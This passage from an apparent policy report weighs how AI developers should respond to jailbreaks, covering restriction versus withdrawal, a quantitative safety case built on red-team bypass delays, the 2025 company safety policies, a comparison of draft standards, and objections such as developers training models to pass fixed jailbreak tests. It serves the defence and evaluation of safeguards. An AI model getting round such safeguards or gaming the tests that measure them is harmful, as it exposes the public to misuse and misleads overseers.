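While the technique is secret, the company should keep the model running and repair it, although this is only slightly better than restricting it. As soon as the technique is public, the company should restrict the model. Restriction becomes the better choice when about 7% of attackers can bypass the model's refusals, so a cautious company might restrict the model immediately in case the technique leaks.

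When the jailbreak technique is public, restriction is better than taking the model offline only if it prevents at least 70% of the harm. A very broad jailbreak might defeat restriction, because attackers could disguise their requests as ordinary programming or writing.

The repair needs its own pass mark. The company could have an independent tester try 300 variations of the technique and lift the restriction only if all of them fail. If no repair passes, the company could offer the affected abilities only to vetted users.

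These decisions depend on factors that neither severity scale includes, such as the number of attackers, the damage from an attack, the quality of monitoring and the value of the model. A rating of "high" isn't enough for a company to decide whether to withdraw a model, because the same jailbreak might justify restricting one model and withdrawing another. Kumari describes the Forum's framework as a way to decide which weaknesses to fix first, and it is much better suited to that.

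None of these decisions affects the copies of an open-weight model that people already have, so a standard would have to judge such a model with its refusals removed.

### Safety cases

A safety case can include the quantities that a severity score leaves out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets one out for offensive cyber abilities. It starts with the claim that a model doesn't have abilities that pose an unacceptable risk and divides this into narrower claims. For each way an attack might happen, the developer chooses test tasks to represent it, decides how to run them and links the results to the main claim.

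A developer can use this argument only for a fairly weak model. If a model fails the tests, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Clymer and colleagues worked out how to make that case in 2025. In their method, a red team measures how long a bypass takes, and the developer puts this delay into a formula for attackers' persistence to calculate the remaining uplift. The developer releases the model only if the expected harm is below the limit.

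In the earlier case, safeguards add 90 days to a 30-day attack. Suppose half of the remaining attackers give up every 30 days. Without safeguards, half of all attackers would finish, causing, say, $800 million of expected harm a year. With safeguards, 6.25% persist for the full 120 days, and expected harm falls to $100 million. If the limit is $50 million, the model fails. The developer has to strengthen the safeguards until they add 120 days instead of 90, which halves expected harm to $50 million.

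This method turns a tolerable level of harm into a target that a red team can test. It also shows how fast a developer must respond. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that cuts the delay to one day, expected harm returns to about $780 million a year. At that rate, harm would reach the annual allowance of $50 million in about 23 days. A developer that needs two months to repair a jailbreak therefore cannot make this safety case, however strong its safeguards are at release.

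The weak point of this estimate is its assumption about attackers' patience, which nobody has measured. If half of them gave up every 60 days instead of every 30, a 90-day delay would cut the harm by a factor of less than three rather than eight. A red team's effort is also an imperfect guide to how long attackers would need. Its members may be much faster than most attackers, but one exceptionally skilled outsider could beat them and publish the jailbreak.

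The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards set out a similar argument but don't prescribe a formula. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release and explains why this is sufficient. The principles are easier to follow than a full quantitative model, but they leave more room for a developer to call weak evidence sufficient.

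### The companies' own rules

The largest developers already apply parts of such a standard to themselves. In the 2025 versions of their rules, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all linked stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, but they described the required strength differently. Anthropic required protection against persistent attempts at misuse, supported by red-teaming, monitoring and quick repairs. OpenAI required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before it released a model with "High" capability, and during development of a model with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind required a safety case, which an internal governance body had to approve before general release.

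Google DeepMind's rule came closest to a formal release decision, and Anthropic's to a description of the attacker. None of the three versions set a numerical limit on how often a jailbreak could succeed. The companies could also revise the rules and judge their own compliance, so a competitor or regulator could not easily show that a release had broken them.

The table compares the outside drafts with the eight parts of a standard. The third column covers both Anthropic's scale and the Forum's.

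| Part | Minimal Standard 1.0 | Severity scales | Clymer and colleagues' safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Weapons and cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Depends on the threat |
| Capability trigger | None; covers all frontier models | None | A model whose misuse could cause severe harm |
| Attacker | Combines known techniques | Reflected in ease of use and discovery | Varies in patience |
| Pass mark | No attack works on 75% of a domain | None | Expected harm below a limit |
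| Over-refusal | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Tester | FAR.AI | Anyone rating a jailbreak | The developer's red team |
| Repetition | With major releases | When the baseline changes | Throughout deployment |
| After failure | Private report to the developer | Helps rank repairs | Respond before harm passes the limit |

The drafts fit together fairly well. The Minimal Standard could screen out models with obvious weaknesses, a safety case could support the release of those that pass, and a severity scale could guide the response to later jailbreaks. The one part missing from all of them is a limit on over-refusal, so a deployment standard would have to add a test like Scale AI's.

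### Objections to a standard

If a standard's tests stay fixed, developers can learn which attacks they include and train models to refuse those while leaving them vulnerable to others. FAR.AI's software can even generate training examples for this purpose. FAR.AI would welcome such training because it blocks attacks that real criminals use, but passing the tests would then be weaker evidence that a model resists attacks in general.

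Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some of the test secret and changing it regularly. Scale AI has a private set of prompts, and FAR.AI samples from more than 100 million possible combinations. MLCommons (2026) plans to review its list of attack types as new ones appear while keeping it stable enough to compare results over time. A standard could likewise use a fixed set of tests for comparisons and a fresh set to decide whether a model passes. This wouldn't catch attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a standard also needs rules for what happens after release.

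Critics can also object that the Forum's members build the models its scale would rate. The members would benefit from a scale that made most jailbreaks look minor. In congressional testimony, Meserole (2026) noted that the Forum has a policy against lobbying, but it is registered as a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations.

Companies have to be involved because they know the most about how people attack their models and how long repairs take. The choices the scale leaves to raters, especially the baseline for capability gain, are a greater danger than its wording. A company could lower a score by deciding that other tools can do the same thing. An independent body should therefore maintain the baseline and check a sample of ratings, even if companies write the first draft.

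A more practical concern is that a demanding standard could leave the market to a few large companies, because start-ups can't hire as many specialists as OpenAI to meet it.

Testing need not cost much. Judging by FAR.AI's average prices per jailbreak, its random search cost about $3,700 in fees for Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skilled staff would cost much more, but several developers could share an independent testing service. Developers have published descriptions of many of the defences, and Anthropic's latest classifiers add little to the cost of running a model. Governments could pay for shared classifiers that small companies could adapt.

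A capability trigger would exempt most small developers, because few of them build models that could help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The few that do should not get a weaker standard because they are small, since an attacker can use a small company's model as easily as a large one's. *Guardrails Under Test* also proposes duties for inference providers, the companies that run other developers' models for customers. An inference provider could add classifiers and monitoring to an open-weight model on its own servers, and the cost would fall on a business that earns money from each request.
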